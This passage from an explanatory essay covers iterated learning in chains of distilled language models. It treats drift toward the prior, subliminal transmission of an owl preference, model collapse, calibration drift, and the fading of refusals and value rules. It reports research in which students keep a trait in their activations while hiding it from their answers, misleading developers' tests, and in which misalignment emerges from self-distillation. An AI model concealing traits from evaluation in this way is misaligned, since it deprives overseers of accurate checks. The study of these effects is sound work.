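Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the end point for ideal learners. Each learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), which gives a probability to every hypothesis *h* about what produced the data. It sees data *d* from the previous learner and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

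$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Each learner then draws one hypothesis at random according to its new probabilities and uses it to write data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds *h* approaches *P*(*h*), whichever hypothesis the first teacher held.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Its data then have probability *P*(*d*), and the chance that the next learner draws *h* is

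$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

Once a chain of learners reaches the prior, it stays there. It gets there from any starting point as long as it can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. The prior affects every step, while the first teacher's data enter the chain only once.

A model's refusals make a convenient example. Suppose a teacher refuses 90% of some kind of request, and each student sees *n* of its predecessor's answers to such requests. Give every student a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which has the same effect as having already seen *a* refusals and *b* other answers. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, use this model, with *a* equal to *b*, for people learning how often speakers use a word. A student that sees *x* refusals estimates the rate, on average, as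 (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). After *t* students, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_t] = m + \left(\frac{n}{n+a+b}\right)^{t}(\theta_0 - m), \qquad m = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is the earlier formula for copying and rebuilding, applied once per generation. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the students' prior average is 10%, and the expected refusal rates are:

| Relevant answers each student sees | After one step | After five | After ten |
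| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 70% | 29% | 15% |
| 300 | 87% | 78% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 89% | 87% |

More data slows the drift without changing where it leads.

These are averages, and individual chains keep moving even in the long run. With this prior, about 37% of very long chains would have a refusal rate below 5% at any given moment, and about 8% would have a rate above 25%. Individual chains can also change a lot while the average stays the same. Reali and Griffiths consider learners whose prior favours using one of two competing words nearly all the time. If the first speaker uses each word half the time, the average over many chains stays at 50%, but most individual chains end up using one word almost exclusively. In their experiments, this preference was undetectable in one generation of participants but very clear after a few. By analogy, if the first teacher refuses a type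 of request half the time, later students could end up always refusing it or always answering it.

Student models aren't ideal learners, and in particular they don't draw a hypothesis at random from a set of beliefs. The averages in the table stay the same if each student adopts its average estimate instead, but the theorem doesn't cover every way of learning. If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data each one passes on.

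A 2007 experiment with 288 students at the University of Louisiana tested the prediction on people. Participants learned which height of vertical bar went with each width of horizontal bar. They then took a test without feedback, and each person's answers became the next person's training examples, forming chains of nine generations. Earlier research had shown that the easiest rule for people to learn is that height rises with width. The first person in each chain learned that rule, the opposite rule, a U-shaped rule or random pairings.

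In 28 of the 32 chains, participants ended up with height rising in step with width, whatever the first person had learned. Three chains settled on the opposite rule and one didn't settle. The random pairings had disappeared after a few generations. The direction of the drift is clear, but 32 chains were too few to check whether each rule appeared as often as expected from people's prior.

### An owl preference over ten generations

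Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) ran the owl experiment from subliminal learning as a chain. They made the first teachers by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that praised owls. Each teacher continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter removed every answer containing anything but digits, spaces and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, and that copy wrote lists for the next fresh copy, up to the tenth generation.

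The test had 20 questions that asked the model to choose an animal. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers, while the teachers named one every time. Over three chains, the first generation of students named an owl in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%.

Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the data were favourable. They trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight named owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and the two chosen teachers had high shares. The teacher with the lowest share supplied only 444 usable lists, and its student didn't pick up the preference. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 lists, its student named owls in 3.9% of answers to a separate set of questions, down from 36.7%. The experiment shows that a preference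 can last ten generations, but because the teachers were selected this way, 21.1% is not an estimate for a typical teacher.

The fading also slowed, which the formula doesn't predict. If the students' prior rate is zero, as the original model's answers suggest, each generation should keep the same share of the previous one's rate under the formula. The first step is a special case, because the teachers learned from text about owls and the students from numbers. Over the next four steps, each student kept 86% of its predecessor's rate on average, and over the last five it kept 93%. If the share had stayed at 86%, the tenth generation would have named owls in 14% of answers.

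The rate may level off above zero. A curve with a floor of 23% fits the ten points slightly better than one that falls to zero, though Vo and colleagues don't think ten generations can settle this. A floor would be a problem for the simple model, because the chain would settle well above anything the original model does. But the preference may also fade at different speeds for different questions. If half the questions lost 25% of their rate at each step and half lost 5%, the first step would keep 85% overall, and 35% would remain after nine steps, compared with the observed 38%.

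The students lost the preference even though each trained on roughly 20,000 to 29,000 lists. They kept only about 90% of the rate per step, which in the formula means that all those lists together had only nine times the weight of the student's prior. The *n* in the formula has to count evidence about the trait rather than lists, and a list of numbers contains very little evidence about owls.

### Present in the model, absent from its answers

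The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed this prompt, the three tenth-generation students named no owls in 180 answers. The original teachers still named owls in 75 to 87% of answers without it.

The preference hadn't disappeared from the students, though. Vo and colleagues measured how training had shifted each teacher's activations away from the original model's, and how far each student had moved in the same direction. They defined that direction using only the teachers of the other two chains. With the default prompt, tenth-generation students kept about 58% of their teachers' shift in activations, compared with 21% in their answers. Without the prompt, they still moved in the teachers' direction on all 20 questions, by 26 to 29% as much as the teachers did.

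A shift in that direction is weak evidence about owls by itself, because the students had also moved along a decoy direction that Vo and colleagues built from two sets of questions about dolphins. A more convincing test added a student's own shift to the original model's activations. Without a system prompt, the original model then named owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students that supplied the shifts named none. Shifts from two comparison chains, one without an owl-loving teacher and the other from the teacher with 444 usable lists, produced no owls. The added shift was almost as large as the activations it changed, so the test shows that the shift can produce the preference but not that it does so in normal use.

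The simplest explanation is that the students learned to express the preference only in the setting where they had trained, as in Nief and colleagues' experiment. A developer who tests a student with the wrong prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that a trait has disappeared. Looking inside the model is difficult, because this measurement required the teachers and knowledge of what to look for. Vo and colleagues didn't test whether a student that never names owls can still pass on the preference.

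### Rare words and real data

Long chains can damage a model's language as well as its traits. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare content and eventually perform worse, a process called model collapse. Other researchers soon found that collapse doesn't occur if developers add the model-written text to real data instead of replacing the real data (reviewed in Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, 2026).

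Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied which features of language disappear first. They ran chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The rarest quarter of 50 grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original variety, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. Among irregular verbs, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived all ten.

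Some chains also filtered passages for usefulness. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether its meaning survived summarising. Only the top-scoring 70% went into training. The table gives results for LLaMA-2.

| Measure | Start | Generation 3, no filter | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
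| Correlation between sentence form and meaning | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of known words and structures | 34% | 39% | 21% | 41% |
| Regular forms among English verbs | 62% | 69% | 87% | 71% |

Keeping a random 70% of passages didn't help. The correlation between form and meaning ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. So the filter helped because of which passages it kept, not how many it removed.

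Guo and colleagues attribute these changes to the learners' biases, as in the chain theorem. However, the sampling method can explain the loss of rare forms. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and skipped the least likely tokens, which removes rare forms at every generation whatever the learner's prior. The early rise in the correlation between form and meaning is better evidence for their theory. The correlation also rose when the chain started from perfectly regular artificial text, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. Guo and colleagues estimate that, with five runs per condition, their nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only 81 to 83% of the time, so a difference this small is uncertain.

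The formula for refusals can show why real data helps. Suppose each student sees *m* extra answers from outside the chain, with a constant refusal rate *s*. The average then settles at

$$\theta^* = \frac{ms+a}{m+a+b}$$

If every generation includes 30 of the original teacher's answers and the prior stays the same, the chain settles at 70% instead of 10%. But this works only if the added answers show the trait. If the 30 answers came from people who decline 5% of such requests, the chain would settle at about 6%. Human text can therefore keep a model's language from collapsing without helping to preserve the first teacher's traits.

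Outside evidence can even let a chain improve. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) simulates learners who each observe the world once and then pass on their whole belief, including how sure they are, through a limited channel. Later learners did worse than the first when the channel carried less than about 7 bits per step, but nearly as well as with perfect communication when it carried more than about 10. Students in a chain of output-only distillation lack both advantages, since they get samples instead of beliefs and usually no new evidence.

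### When one model keeps training

The chain theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior. Vo's and Guo's chains approximate this by starting each generation from a fresh copy of the same model. If a developer instead keeps training one model on its own outputs, each round starts from the weights the last one produced, and nothing pulls the model back to its original tendencies.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two approaches. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism, and had each generation write the training text for the next. When each generation was a fresh copy of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly faded or held steady. A mystical tone stayed at about the same strength when each generation trained on at least 250 answers,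 and it lasted 20 generations in some chains.

Traits rarely grew, and small changes in the amount of data could decide whether they did. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but faded almost to zero with 26. When a trait did grow, the answers usually became less coherent, and in one chain they turned into strings of lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only with preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, and mostly when each round continued from the previous model. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model, so some growth is expected. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

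Of the three properties, researchers have directly tested only calibration over several rounds of training on sampled answers. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers for five rounds, carrying its weights over from one round to the next. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. But after they corrected for its initial overconfidence, it ended up 4.9 percentage points too confident. Accuracy on the fifth of its answers that it was most sure of fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that overconfidence grew with three self-improvement methods, and that recalibrating the model at the end removed much of it.

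Training on one's own answers doesn't have to cause this. If a model *p* trains on exact samples from itself, the average push on its weights is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Sumit and colleagues traced most of the change to training on each answer twice, and the rest to leaving out unlikely tokens when sampling. When the model trained only once on each answer and no tokens were left out, the variety of its answers stayed constant, whereas in the standard set-up it had fallen by 60%. That result comes from a single run, and the model's confidence on the multiple-choice test still drifted, this time to 7.3 points too low. Replacing half the answers with correct reference answers can prevent collapse, but it made the model 19 points underconfident.

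Small distortions in sampling can also add up when each student is a fresh copy. For example, a teacher might give the more likely of two answers a probability of 0.70. If each model is sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and each student matches its data exactly, that probability rises to 0.72 in the first student and 0.92 in the tenth.

Nobody in these experiments tracked a stated confidence such as "80% sure" along a chain of students, but the earlier breakdown of a student's overconfidence suggests that the error would grow with each student. If every student repeats "80% sure" but is three percentage points less accurate than its teacher, a figure that was right for the first teacher would be 30 points too high for the tenth student.

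### Refusals and values after many steps

The evidence about refusals in output-only chains is indirect, so any conclusion is an inference. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that models can lose most of their refusals over repeated rounds. But those models kept their weights between rounds and learned from full probabilities, with a cue added to the teacher's prompt.

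The wording of refusals should last longest, because stock sentences are frequent and frequent forms survived best in Guo and colleagues' chains. The rule for when to refuse should fade faster, at a rate that depends on how many relevant requests each generation's prompts include. In the earlier example, an idealised learner that initially refused 10% of requests learned from a teacher that refused 90%. If that learner began a chain with 200 examples per step, the tenth student would refuse about 41%. With five examples per step, the second student would refuse only 13%.

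Filtering could speed this up. A usefulness filter like Guo and colleagues' keeps clear and informative text, and a refusal contains little information, so it might remove most refusals in every generation. A developer who wants to keep refusals would have to exempt them from the filter or add the original teacher's refusals to each new training set.

Roe and colleagues' chains are the closest evidence on value-laden judgment, because their models answered personal dilemmas. Roe and colleagues measured a tendency, namely how strongly a trait influenced the answers. A tendency that appears in nearly every answer should last for many steps, because each student gets a lot of evidence about it. A rule for weighing one consideration against another is more easily lost, because few answers distinguish it from similar rules.

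The two advisers, one protecting the user's choice and the other avoiding blame, show how such a rule could disappear unnoticed. Suppose a student of the first adviser has a 10% chance of learning the second one's rule instead, and the reverse happens 5% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two hypotheses gives the share of chains that hold the first rule in the long run:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.10} = \frac{1}{3}$$

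After ten steps, 46% of chains that began with the rule of protecting choice would still have it. But the two rules differ in only five of the 100 original cases, so a developer who checked each new student on all 100 would hardly notice the change.
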